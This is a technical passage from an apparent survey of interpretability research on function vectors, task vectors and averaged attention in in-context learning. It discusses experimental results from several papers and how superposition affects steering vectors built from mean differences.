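(copy last) + (capital of first) − (copy first)

If each vector is the sum of a position, an operation and a common remainder, the result should be the vector for naming the capital of the last item. In GPT-J this composite scored 60% on that task, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from the task directly and 32% for the model given ten examples. The same arithmetic worked badly for naming the antonym of the last item, where the composite scored 7% and the model given ten examples scored 25%.

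### One prompt instead of many

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a similar effect without averaging over prompts. Their method runs the model on one list of examples followed by a dummy query, as in "hot → cold, fast → slow, tall →". It takes the residual stream h* at the last arrow in one layer and puts it in place of the residual stream h at the arrow in "good →". Replacing is the same as adding a difference:

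h + (h* − h) = h*

This erases what the model had computed at the arrow up to that layer, but later layers can still read "good" from its own position. Because the dummy query differs from the real one, h* can't contain the real answer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes this separation in its definition of a task vector.

Hendel and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the model first compresses the examples S into a task vector θ(S), then uses that vector to produce an answer from the query. A vector from one prompt still contains traces of "tall" and of the particular examples, which an average would mostly remove. But some averaging already happens within a prompt that has many examples. If the head in the invented example spread its 0.85 evenly over ten answers, the rule would account for 53% of its output in a single prompt, not 18%.

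The average isn't consistently better. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of vector in GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt. The function vector scored higher on antonyms, at 35.2% to 29.6%. The task vector scored higher on naming the country of a landmark, at 69.9% to 60.9%, and the instrument a musician plays, at 30.1% to 11.3%. (The antonym score is lower than the 48.2% above because Saglam and colleagues counted every query, including those GPT-J gets wrong with examples.) Function vectors also use selected heads rather than the whole residual stream, so these results don't isolate the effect of averaging. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also uses selected heads but takes a separate function vector from each prompt.

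Where the vector comes from matters under both methods. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that, in Qwen3 models, the vectors that worked came mainly from the colons where the model is about to answer. It also reports that when a task combined independent subtasks, a vector often covered only part of it.

### Mappings that one vector can't express

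A deeper limit may come from compressing several examples into one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector works like a single worked example, formed as a weighted sum of the original examples. They derived the consequences in a simplified transformer that learns to infer a matrix from pairs of vectors (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Up to a constant factor, its estimate is

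W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and it answers a query x with Wx. If a task vector has replaced the examples, only one pair (x*, y*) remains, and the answer is

Wx = y*·(x*·x)

The number in brackets depends on the query, but the answer always lies along y*. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one.

A rank-one matrix W can't perform most swaps. Suppose a task requires Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y are then outputs of W, so they lie along y*, and y = kx for some number k. Applying W twice to x gives k²x, which has to equal x, so k is 1 or −1. W can therefore swap x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

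Dong and colleagues tested this in a real model, the original Llama 7B, by mixing tasks with their inverses. One prompt began "a → A, B → b, c → C", so the model had to change lower case to upper case and upper case to lower.

| Task | One direction, ten examples | One direction, task vector | Both directions, ten examples | Both directions, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the case of a letter | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
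| "go" and "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| "go" and "went" | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |

The letter task is the clearest failure. The model made no mistakes when it had examples, but with the vector it produced the right letter and got the case right only about half the time. The French and past-tense results are weaker evidence because the model also did poorly on those swaps when it had examples.

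Copying a letter and giving an antonym worked in both directions, at 98% and 73% respectively with the vector. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions, y = x and y = −x. This fits copying well but is less convincing for antonyms, because a model might not represent "sad" as the exact negative of "happy".

The letter task result may also have a simpler explanation. If the dummy query was a capital, the residual stream at its arrow may already have contained "answer in lower case". Injecting that would give the right case for about half of all new queries, close to the observed 55%. The vector would then fail because it captured only half of the rule, and a different vector might still capture all of it.

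Two further results suggest that the single-example interpretation is too simple. In Llama 13B, a task vector with no examples scored 85.2% on a group of grammatical tasks, while one real example scored 56.2%. The vector clearly isn't equivalent to an ordinary example, but this doesn't refute the conjecture, because a weighted combination of ten examples could be more informative than any one of them. Dong and colleagues also injected a different vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt. On the swaps, this scored only one or two percentage points higher than a single vector, so having just one vector was probably not the main obstacle.

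### Examples and instructions

People also specify tasks with instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from such instructions for about 50 tasks. They used the same procedure except for the corrupted prompts. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with either unrelated text that was about as probable under the model or the instruction for another task.

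The instruction vectors raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different heads than the vectors built from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Both overlaps exceed chance, since two random sets of 20 heads from these models would share fewer than one on average.

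This fits the finding in *Shared Lexical Task Representations* that the two kinds of prompt use some of the same heads. The exact overlap depends on counting only the top 20 heads, and this cut-off matters more for instructions, whose top heads had much smaller indirect effects. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the model spreads a task over more heads when it is given as an instruction.

In most tests, vectors built from example prompts with the heads selected for instructions worked better than vectors built from instruction prompts with the heads selected for examples. The instruction heads seem to play some part when the model reads examples, while many of the example heads seem to do little when it reads an instruction. Post-training also mattered more for instructions than for examples. Instruction vectors worked better in models trained to follow instructions, and in several cases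 a vector from the post-trained model also worked in its base model.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean they contain complementary information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes helped just as much, so part of the benefit came from making a larger change to the activations.

### Alternatives to the plain mean

The function vector gives ten heads a weight of 1 and the other 438 a weight of 0. Saglam and colleagues instead trained a weight for every head and computed one vector per layer:

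vₗ = ωₗ₁āₗ₁ + ωₗ₂āₗ₂ + … + ωₗ₁₆āₗ₁₆

where āₗⱼ is the average output of head j in layer l. For each task they adjusted the weights to make the right answer more probable on shuffled prompts, leaving the model itself unchanged. In GPT-J with no examples, this raised accuracy on antonyms from the function vector's 35.2% to 53.5%, and on English to French from 23.4% to 53.5%. Its one defeat in 30 comparisons was at picking out place names, where it scored 27.3% and the function vector 37.9%.

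Some of this gain may come from adding a vector in every layer, not from the weights. In-Context Vectors, which also uses a separate vector for each layer but takes it from a principal component, reached 46.4% on antonyms. Training the weights also required many thousands of labelled examples per task. The trained weights ranged from −3 to 3 with no clear pattern, so they indicate little about which heads normally carry a task.

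A vector can also vary with the query. In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a small GPT-2 model reads the query and produces a vector for each layer of a larger model. Training adjusts the small model and a linear map while the larger model stays fixed. On 20 tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.1% with these vectors, 55.2% with 16 examples in the prompt, and 31.1% without vectors or examples. In mathematics, it scored slightly lower with the vectors (25.8%) than with the examples (26.7%).

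The comparison with examples is uneven because Kang and colleagues trained the small model on labelled data. A fairer comparison is with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, which scored 56.0%. They didn't test function vectors, so the size of the improvement over a plain average of head outputs is unknown.

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a good vector should reproduce the effect of the examples on all the answer probabilities, not just on the top answer. Their measure is

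d = average over queries of KL(probabilities with examples ‖ probabilities with vector)

Suppose the examples give "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, while the vector gives 0.6 and 0.4. "Positive" is the more likely answer in both cases, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but d is 0.23. Computing d doesn't require correct labels. Across four existing methods and four classification tasks, lower d was correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

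Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to reduce d. Let h(x) be the residual stream in the last layer for query x without examples, and h*(x) the same with examples. If one vector had to serve every query, the mean of h*(x) − h(x) would give the smallest average squared error. They allow the vector to depend on the query instead:

v(x) = W·h(x)

and choose the matrix W so that v(x) comes close to h*(x) − h(x) on 256 unlabelled queries, with a penalty on large entries. The table gives the average accuracy on eight classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story.

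| Method | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Linear map | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 30 examples in the prompt | 83.0% | 82.7% |

Function vectors barely helped here, although they had worked for antonyms and capitals. The linear map, W, beat the next-best existing method by 9.2 points in Llama 2 13B and 4.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but still fell short of using the examples. W is also far more flexible than a single vector, since for Llama 3.1 8B it contains about 16.8 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a fixed vector. Because W acts after the last layer, it approximates the result of in-context learning without triggering any of the computation that normally produces it.

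### What a successful injection shows

The antonym vector is enough to make GPT-J give opposites on prompts like "good:", which it answers with "bad", but the vector doesn't contain the procedure for finding them. A fixed offset that turned the vector for "hot" into the one for "cold" would also have to turn "cold" back into "hot". Adding it twice would then change nothing, so the offset would have to be zero. The model must therefore find each word's opposite using knowledge stored in its weights.

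Todd and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from comparing layers. Function vectors lost most of their effect when added at late layers, which suggested that they needed nonlinear computation in the layers that followed. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, instead trained vectors directly, by adding them to prompts without examples and adjusting their entries until the right answers became more probable. These vectors retained some effect in late layers, and later layers transformed them in a largely linear way, by rotating and stretching them. Function vectors may therefore lose their effect in late layers partly because an extracted vector has the wrong form for those layers.

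The trained vectors also show why successful injection can't establish how the model normally works. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors added in early layers matched or beat the model's accuracy with eight examples in the prompt, averaged over seven datasets. But the training never used the activations that examples produce. A vector can therefore trigger a task even if nothing like it occurs when the model reads examples.

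Reproducing the output probabilities doesn't establish how a model uses examples either. Kwon and colleagues adapted their method to transfer task vectors from Qwen 2.5 72B to the 7B version, and the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% with its own vectors to 80.0%. The transferred vectors came from the larger model's activations, so their success is little evidence of how the smaller one uses examples.

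Function vectors are more plausibly part of the normal process, since they average the outputs of heads processing real few-shot prompts. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tested whether those heads are also needed. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they identified the heads on 26 tasks and mean-ablated them on 19 others. Few-shot accuracy fell much more than when they ablated random heads.

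Yin and Steinhardt also compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Some heads scored highly on both measures. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

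So the heads are necessary for much of the models' few-shot ability, and their averages can be sufficient to trigger a task. But the ablation removed both the average and everything specific to each prompt, so it doesn't show which part of the heads' output the model uses. A more direct test would leave the examples in place and replace each head's output with its mean over other prompts for the same task. Accuracy would hold up if the model could do without the prompt-specific part, and fall if the average left out something the model needs. Adler and colleagues depart from the plain mean in another way, by building function vectors from a task's deviations from an average.

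## Averaged attention and the computation it misses

Adler and colleagues average over ordinary text instead of prompts for one task, and use the result to predict what a head will add to the residual stream on any prompt. They call the prediction a mean field, a term from physics for methods that replace many individual interactions with their average. The difference between a head's actual output and the prediction is an estimate of the head's context-dependent computation.

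### Predicting a head's output from averages

The method groups tokens by type, meaning their entry in the model's vocabulary. Every occurrence of "bank" has the same type, although its vector in the residual stream differs between sentences about rivers and sentences about money. For each head, Adler and colleagues measured two kinds of average on about two million tokens of web text:

- W(s, t), the average attention that a token of type s gives to each available occurrence of type t
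- μ(t), the average value vector of tokens of type t

To predict the head's output at the last token of a new prompt, they look up W for every type in the prompt and rescale the numbers to add up to one. If type t occurs nₜ times, its predicted share of the attention is

Âₜ = nₜ·W(s, t) / [n₁·W(s, 1) + n₂·W(s, 2) + …]

and the predicted output is

ẑ = Â₁μ₁ + Â₂μ₂ + …

This depends on which tokens the prompt contains but not on their order. For example, "the dog bit the man today" and "the man bit the dog today" give identical predictions at "today".

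The actual output is z = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + …, where Aₜ is the attention that type t really receives in this prompt and vₜ is the value the head reads there. To compare it with the prediction, add and subtract Â₁v₁ + Â₂v₂ + …, which combines predicted attention with actual values. The result is

z − ẑ = Σ(Aₜ − Âₜ)·vₜ + Σ Âₜ·(vₜ − μₜ)

The sum containing Aₜ − Âₜ comes from unusual attention. The sum containing vₜ − μₜ comes from values that the context has altered.

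Suppose a head can attend only to "river" and "bank", and one entry of its output is high for anything to do with water.

| | Predicted attention | Actual attention | Average value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| "bank" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 |

Here "bank" has a value of 4 because earlier layers have already combined it with "river". The predicted output is 0.4·5 + 0.6·1 = 2.6, and the actual output is 0.1·5 + 0.9·4 = 4.1. The difference is 1.5. Unusual attention contributes −0.3·5 + 0.3·4 = −0.3 to it, and the altered value contributes 0.6·3 = 1.8.

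The total is fixed, but the split depends on the middle step. If we had combined actual attention with average values, the same 1.5 would have split into −1.2 from attention and 2.7 from values. The split changes because the head attends more to "bank" and the value there is also higher, and the product of these two changes must be counted in one part or the other.

### The mean vector of a token type

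Averaged attention predicts other averages well. Adler and colleagues used it to predict how the mean residual stream vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent token types changes from layer to layer. They started with the input token vectors. At each layer, they added the output predicted from corpus-wide average attention, ran the MLP once on the result, and passed the new vectors to the next layer, without running the model on any text. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and true mean vectors after subtracting the overall mean from both, averaged over types and layers.

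| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| How often words occur near each other | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| None (each token alone) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average attention, shuffled between query types | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

In GPT-2, much of the score comes from the tokens themselves, since running the model on each token alone already gives 0.80. Averaged attention adds much more in Qwen 3 14B. (Qwen's 0.26 for nearby words reflects a numerical instability, so it says little about that method.)

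The procedure did clearly worse in two Llama models, although it predicted attention about as accurately as in the other three models. The error came from running the MLP once on a mean vector, which produces a Jensen gap. The MLP was also the largest source of error in the other three models, where it reduced cosine similarity by 0.02 to 0.03 per layer. Ignoring the link between where a head attends and what it reads there lowered cosine similarity by at most about 0.005.

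But a type's mean vector describes individual activations less well in later layers. After rescaling every dimension to the same variance, Adler and colleagues found that token type explained 90% of the variance at GPT-2's input and about 25% by layer 11. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 85% to about 15%. So most of the variation in late layers is between occurrences of the same type, and even a perfect prediction of the mean would miss it.

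### Models early in training

Averages can replace attention in a model that has barely started training without making its predictions worse. Adler and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training, in sizes of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. At 19 checkpoints, they replaced the output of every head with ẑ and measured the change in next-token loss on new text, in nats. Each extra nat divides the probability the model gives the right token by about 2.7.

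Up to training step 100, replacing the models' attention with averages changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, even though the models had already improved by more than three nats. In all three models, the gap began to grow around step 128 and rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000. By the end of training, the larger models had lower losses than the smaller ones with their own attention but similar losses with the averages, so their advantage depended on computation that the averages leave out.

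The early result is less surprising because the heads had learned little by then. At the start of training, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between token types, compared with more than 20 at the end. Nearly uniform attention is easy to replace with an average. The test also doesn't show whether the heads were doing anything useful, because a model that ignored them and predicted from the current token alone would perform just as well after the replacement. Since the replacement covered only frequent token types, about a third of positions kept their own attention.

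### Prompts that depend on their context

The sharp rise in the gap coincides with the appearance of induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Mary Jones" and later repeats "Mary". A previous-token head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next, so the vector at "Jones" records that "Mary" came before it. At the second "Mary", an induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Jones" and copies it to the output. This computation depends on word order, so ẑ can't reproduce it.

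Adler and colleagues used four kinds of prompt to measure what the averages miss in trained models. Induction prompts contain random tokens followed by a repeat of some of them. Few-shot prompts give five examples of a task such as antonyms or capitals. Natural prompts come from web text. Random prompts use the same random tokens as the induction prompts but stop before any repeat. The table shows how many nats the loss rose when they replaced all the attention with averages, and how many it rose when they kept the attention but shuffled the context.

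| Prompts | GPT-2, averaged attention | GPT-2, shuffled context | Gemma 2 2B, averaged attention | Gemma 2 2B, shuffled context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | +9.2 | +7.1 | +14.0 | +5.0 |
| Few-shot | +9.9 | +5.9 | +18.0 | +6.3 |
| Natural text | +2.4 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| Random tokens | −0.8 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.2 |

A rise of 9.2 nats in loss makes the right token about 10,000 times less probable. On natural text, using averages did about as much damage as shuffling the words. On random tokens, GPT-2 did slightly better with the averages, perhaps because its own heads made it assign more probability to wrong tokens.

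Some of the damage to Gemma must have come from averaged attention misleading the later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than from missing information. With averaged attention, the loss on few-shot prompts rose by 18.0 nats. A uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.5 nats, so the model gave the right answer far less probability than a uniform guess would. The loss also rose by 2.0 nats on random tokens, where there is no pattern to find, which also suggests spoofing.

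Comparing the heads' outputs directly avoids this problem. Adler and colleagues define a head's deviation as 1 minus the cosine between z and ẑ. In GPT-2, the average deviation across heads was 0.46 on induction prompts and 0.29 on random tokens, and nearly all of the difference came from unusual attention. In Gemma, the average was 0.50 on few-shot prompts and 0.41 on random tokens. Altered values accounted for this difference, contributing 0.21 on few-shot prompts and 0.08 on random tokens, while unusual attention contributed 0.29 and 0.33 respectively. Random tokens produce a lot of unusual attention because such sequences hardly ever occur in normal text, so unusual attention alone doesn't indicate useful computation. The deviation separates these kinds of prompt on average, but it doesn't reliably rank individual prompts of the same kind.

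Two further tests connect the deviation to induction heads. When GPT-2 processed the same 128-token passage twice, its average deviation jumped at the start of the second copy, just as its loss dropped. The head whose deviation rose most was a known induction head. In Pythia 160M, the heads with the highest deviation early in training were no more likely than others to behave like induction heads. By step 512, deviation and induction-like behavior had a rank correlation of 0.37 across heads, and the correlation peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed.

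### Why previous-token heads look ordinary

Adler and colleagues also ranked GPT-2's 144 heads, but they averaged outputs before comparing them. For each type of query token, they measured the difference between a head's mean actual output and its mean predicted output over the whole corpus. Three induction heads are in the top twenty. The previous-token heads that supply them with information are near the bottom, although the predicted outputs for these heads are wrong on practically every prompt.

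Suppose "good" and "bad" both appear before "day" in every prompt, with "good" directly before it in 70% of prompts and "bad" in the other 30%. At "day", a previous-token head puts all its attention on the word directly before it, so its average attention is 0.7 on "good" and 0.3 on "bad". Using this average to predict attention gives the same weights for every prompt. The predictions match the head's average attention, but each weight is off by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and by 0.7 on the other 30%.

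Errors in predicted attention largely cancel in this way for every head, because Adler and colleagues' estimate of attention is almost unbiased. A head gets a high score only if something else remains after averaging. The values it reads may differ systematically from the average for their type, or there may be a covariance between attention and values, with the head attending more than predicted to a token when that token's value is unusual. Previous-token heads work in early layers, where a token's value still depends mostly on its type. By contrast, an induction head at "Mary" attends to "Jones" when "Jones" contains a record of following "Mary", which it usually lacks in other texts. This probably helps explain why induction heads stand out.

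A low score therefore doesn't mean that a head could work with an average. If we replaced the previous-token heads with their predicted outputs, the activation at "Jones" would no longer encode which word came before it, and the induction heads would have nothing to find. Adler and colleagues suggest a general pattern in which some heads apply the same rule at every position and later heads retrieve the results depending on the context. The indirect-object circuit fits this pattern: several of its duplicate-token heads rank near the bottom, and five of its name mover heads rank in the top twenty.

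A high score isn't specific to in-context learning either. Five of the seven highest-ranked heads mainly carry information about a token's absolute position in the text.

### Function vectors from deviations

Subtracting the corpus prediction from a head's average output on a task gives another kind of function vector:

r = (average output at the final colon of the task's prompts) − (predicted output at a colon in ordinary text)

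This is a difference in means, with the head's usual behaviour at a colon as the baseline. Adler and colleagues also used the length of r to choose heads, which requires only one run per prompt and no shuffled examples. They compared this method with that of Todd and colleagues, who chose heads by indirect effect. They selected ten heads with each method and tested both sets with r and with the plain average. The table shows the share of new queries that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly without examples.

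| Task | Heads chosen by indirect effect, plain average | Same heads, r | Heads chosen by length of r, plain average | Same heads, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
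| Average | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

When heads were chosen by indirect effect, subtracting the baseline helped on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth. When they were chosen by the length of r, it never helped and usually reduced accuracy slightly. Adler and colleagues' complete method and Todd and colleagues' performed about equally on average, at 0.39 and 0.38, but their results differed widely on individual tasks. Choosing heads by the length of r failed completely on capitals and currencies. In Gemma, the two methods agreed on only two or three of the ten heads for each task. In GPT-J, they agreed on four to seven and performed equally well on every task.

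The clearest example of what such a vector can lose comes from GPT-2 small. Adding r from the capitals task to a prompt without examples made the model name a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the capital of the country in the query. Adding the plain average never produced a capital. When Adler and colleagues decoded the vector for the best single head into words, capitals from the original prompts had a median rank of 9 in the vocabulary, capitals in neither the original prompts nor the test had a median rank of 34, and unrelated words ranked around 21,000th. The vector therefore represents capitals as a category, with those from the original prompts represented slightly more strongly.

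GPT-2 can do better when its prompt includes the examples, answering 73% of the few-shot prompts correctly across five tasks. The injection therefore fails to reproduce part of what the model does with a real prompt. Given the same kind of vector, Gemma's later layers did supply the right capital for 91% of queries.

### What the corpus average covers

Estimating W reliably takes many observations of each pair of token types, so the method tracks only the 1,000 most frequent types, which make up 64% to 68% of positions in the corpus. All rarer types share a single average value, so the prediction can't distinguish two uncommon names, for example. In the Pythia experiment, tracking 4,000 types raised coverage to 80% of positions without changing the pattern.

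The prompt tests used GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and the function-vector tests added only GPT-J. The largest model in the study, Qwen 3 14B, was used only in the work on mean vectors. These results do not establish how large the deviations would be in current frontier models, although the growing gap between Pythia models of different sizes suggests that the averages would miss more.

The choice of corpus also affects the predictions. Averages from web text predicted GPT-2's mean vectors in books published before 1919 with a cosine of 0.84, compared with 0.90 for averages from the books themselves and 0.75 for each token alone. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.61. The comparison used four corpora, all English prose, and did not test how well the averages transfer to code, conversation or other languages. It also covered only mean vectors. A head's deviation on a single prompt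 might depend more on the corpus, since text that is unusual for web pages may be ordinary in another corpus.

### A function vector for each prompt

Another way to find out what an average hides is not to take it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* computes a separate function vector for every prompt. The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B, with 20 heads. To find what each example contributes, the method also runs the prompt with the last token able to attend only to example i and the query. This gives a vector vᵢ, and the full vector turns out to be close to a weighted sum:

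v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

A head's attention weights normally change from prompt to prompt, but here each position has one fixed weight for all prompts of a task, so a good fit is not guaranteed. The average cosine between v and the sum was at least 0.925, and injecting the sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy of the full vector.

As a control, the paper fitted each vector using example vectors from other prompts for the same task. The cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85, so a large part of each vector is common to prompts for the same task. This helps explain why averaging over prompts works. The fit was better with examples from the vector's own prompt, which shows that the vector also contains information about that prompt.

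The fixed weights don't show how the model chooses between examples. "Let: let" could be an example of the past tense or of copying, while "make: made" fits only the past tense. In five-example prompts that mixed the two kinds, only examples 2 and 4 were unambiguous. The table gives the fitted weights when the model processed each example separately and when it could use information from earlier examples to process later ones. The last row is for ordinary past-tense prompts, where every example is unambiguous.

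| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Mixed, connected | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| All clear, connected | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Once the examples were connected, the ambiguous third and fifth examples contributed almost nothing. The increase for example 4 is better evidence of selection than the increase for example 2, because example 2 also has the highest weight in ordinary prompts. Attention also shifted toward unambiguous examples. In prompts where three of the ten examples were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the attention on examples when the examples were isolated and 61% when they were connected.

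This selection could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the values they read. The paper separates these by taking attention from one run and values from another. Let F(q, v) be the accuracy after injecting the vector, where q is 1 if the attention comes from connected examples and 0 if it comes from isolated ones, and v does the same for the values. The contribution of attention is

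φ = ½·[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½·[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

and the contribution of values swaps the two roles. With invented accuracies of 0.40 when both are isolated, 0.60 with connected attention only, 0.45 with connected values only and 0.70 with both, attention contributes 0.225 and values 0.075. These add up to the full gain of 0.30. The formula averages over both orders of making the changes, so it avoids the arbitrary choice in the "river" and "bank" example.

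Across models and tasks, attention usually contributed more than values and helped more consistently. The effect of values ranged from beneficial to harmful. This is compatible with Adler and colleagues' result for the same model, where few-shot prompts differed from random tokens mainly in their values, because the two comparisons use different baselines. Even an isolated "made" can draw on "make", which changes its value relative to the corpus average. In the experiment with connected and isolated examples, both conditions include that change, so it cancels.

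The tasks are all short mappings from one item to another. A near-linear sum may not describe longer reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

### How much of a vector's effect is shared

A single vector can also have different effects on different prompts. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) trained two vectors for each task and added them to the token vectors at the model's input. They added the readout vector to the last token and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". They added the context vector to most of the rest of the prompt, including the question and any image. Like those of Yang and colleagues, these vectors were trained on labelled answers rather than computed by averaging activations. On 18 text tasks, five older language models averaged 91.5% with the two vectors and no examples, and 90.8% with 15 examples.

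To measure how uniform the effect is, Ding and colleagues recorded the change Δ that a vector causes in the activation at the last token of each prompt, and computed

‖average Δ‖² / average ‖Δ‖²

This applies the common share to a vector's effects. In Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images, most of the change from the readout vector was common to all prompts. The change from adding the context vector became specific to each prompt from the middle layers onwards, even though the vector was the same every time, because the later layers combined it with each prompt's question and image.

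The model's answers reflect this difference. With the readout vector alone, it wrongly answered "yes" to 45% of the questions whose answer was "no". Adding the context vector reduced this to 26%, but when the answer was "yes", the model still said so about 80% of the time. A uniform push towards "no" would have reduced both percentages. With the context vector alone, the right answer was the most likely of the task's possible answers on 10 percentage points more of the prompts than with no vector. But the model produced the right answer only 0.3% of the time, because it usually didn't give an answer without the readout vector.

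## What superposition and polysemanticity do to an average

Superposition works only if few features are active at once. An average over many prompts doesn't meet this condition because it contains every feature that was active on any of them.

### Sparse activations and dense averages

Write the activation on prompt p as a sum over the model's features:

a(p) = x₁(p)·W₁ + x₂(p)·W₂ + x₃(p)·W₃ + …

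Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and xᵢ(p) is the feature's strength on this prompt, which is zero for most features. If feature i is active on a fraction fᵢ of the prompts, with an average strength of sᵢ when it is active, the mean is

ā = f₁s₁·W₁ + f₂s₂·W₂ + f₃s₃·W₃ + …

The mean weights each direction by its frequency times its strength. For example, an invented model might have 10,000 features, each active on 0.5% of prompts at strength 2, so a typical activation contains 50 of them. Over 1,000 prompts, all but about 70 features are active at least once, so the mean contains nearly 10,000 directions, most with coefficients around 0.01. If the model has one more feature that is active on every prompt, also at strength 2, and the overlaps between features roughly balance out, this feature makes up about 2% of the squared length of a single activation but more than three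 quarters of the squared length of the mean. The rest of the mean is a mixture of thousands of features that never all occur together on a real prompt.

Subtracting a baseline mean turns each coefficient into a difference, δᵢ = fᵢ⁺sᵢ⁺ − fᵢ⁻sᵢ⁻. A feature cancels if its frequency times its strength is the same in both sets of prompts.

The simplest way to read feature j from an activation is to take the dot product with Wⱼ. Adding the difference vector v changes this readout by

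v·Wⱼ = δⱼ + [the sum of δᵢ·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) over all other features i]

The part in square brackets is interference. Averaging removes feature i's share of it only if feature i is equally common in both sets (δᵢ = 0). The target feature is supposed to differ between the sets, so its interference with other features always remains.

### Three features in a plane

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found that the best way to fit three equally important and equally sparse features into two dimensions is to point them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions are then 120 degrees apart:

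W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the first feature is the target, and its mean differs by 1 between the two sets of prompts. The second feature's mean is the same in both sets, and the third's differs by 0.4. The difference vector is

v = W₁ + 0.4·W₃ = (0.8, −0.35)

The vector has a high cosine with the target direction (0.92). The table shows how adding the vector to an activation changes the readouts.

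| Feature | Difference in mean strength | Change in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | +0.8 |
| Second | 0 | −0.7 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The largest side effect is on the second feature, although the prompts were perfectly balanced for it. The target contributes −0.5 of this change and the third feature −0.2, so even a vector containing only the target would lower the second feature's readout by 0.5. The third feature's readout also falls, although that feature was more common in the positive prompts.

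How much harm this does depends on the prompt. The toy models set negative readouts to zero, so lowering the second feature's readout has no effect when that feature is inactive. When it is the only active feature, with strength 1, adding v lowers its readout from 1 to 0.3. On the same prompt, adding v raises the target's readout from −0.5 to only 0.3, compared with 0.8 on a prompt where no feature is active. Interference could therefore be one reason the same steering vector works better on some prompts than on others, though nobody has shown that it explains the variation in real models.

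The vector also has more than one possible explanation. Because W₁ + W₂ + W₃ = 0, the same v equals 0.6·W₁ − 0.4·W₂, so it could reflect more of the first feature and more of the third, or more of the first and less of the second. Sparsity usually identifies the right explanation for a single activation, where strengths can't be negative. This is harder for a difference of means, because strengths can be negative and thousands of features may contribute.

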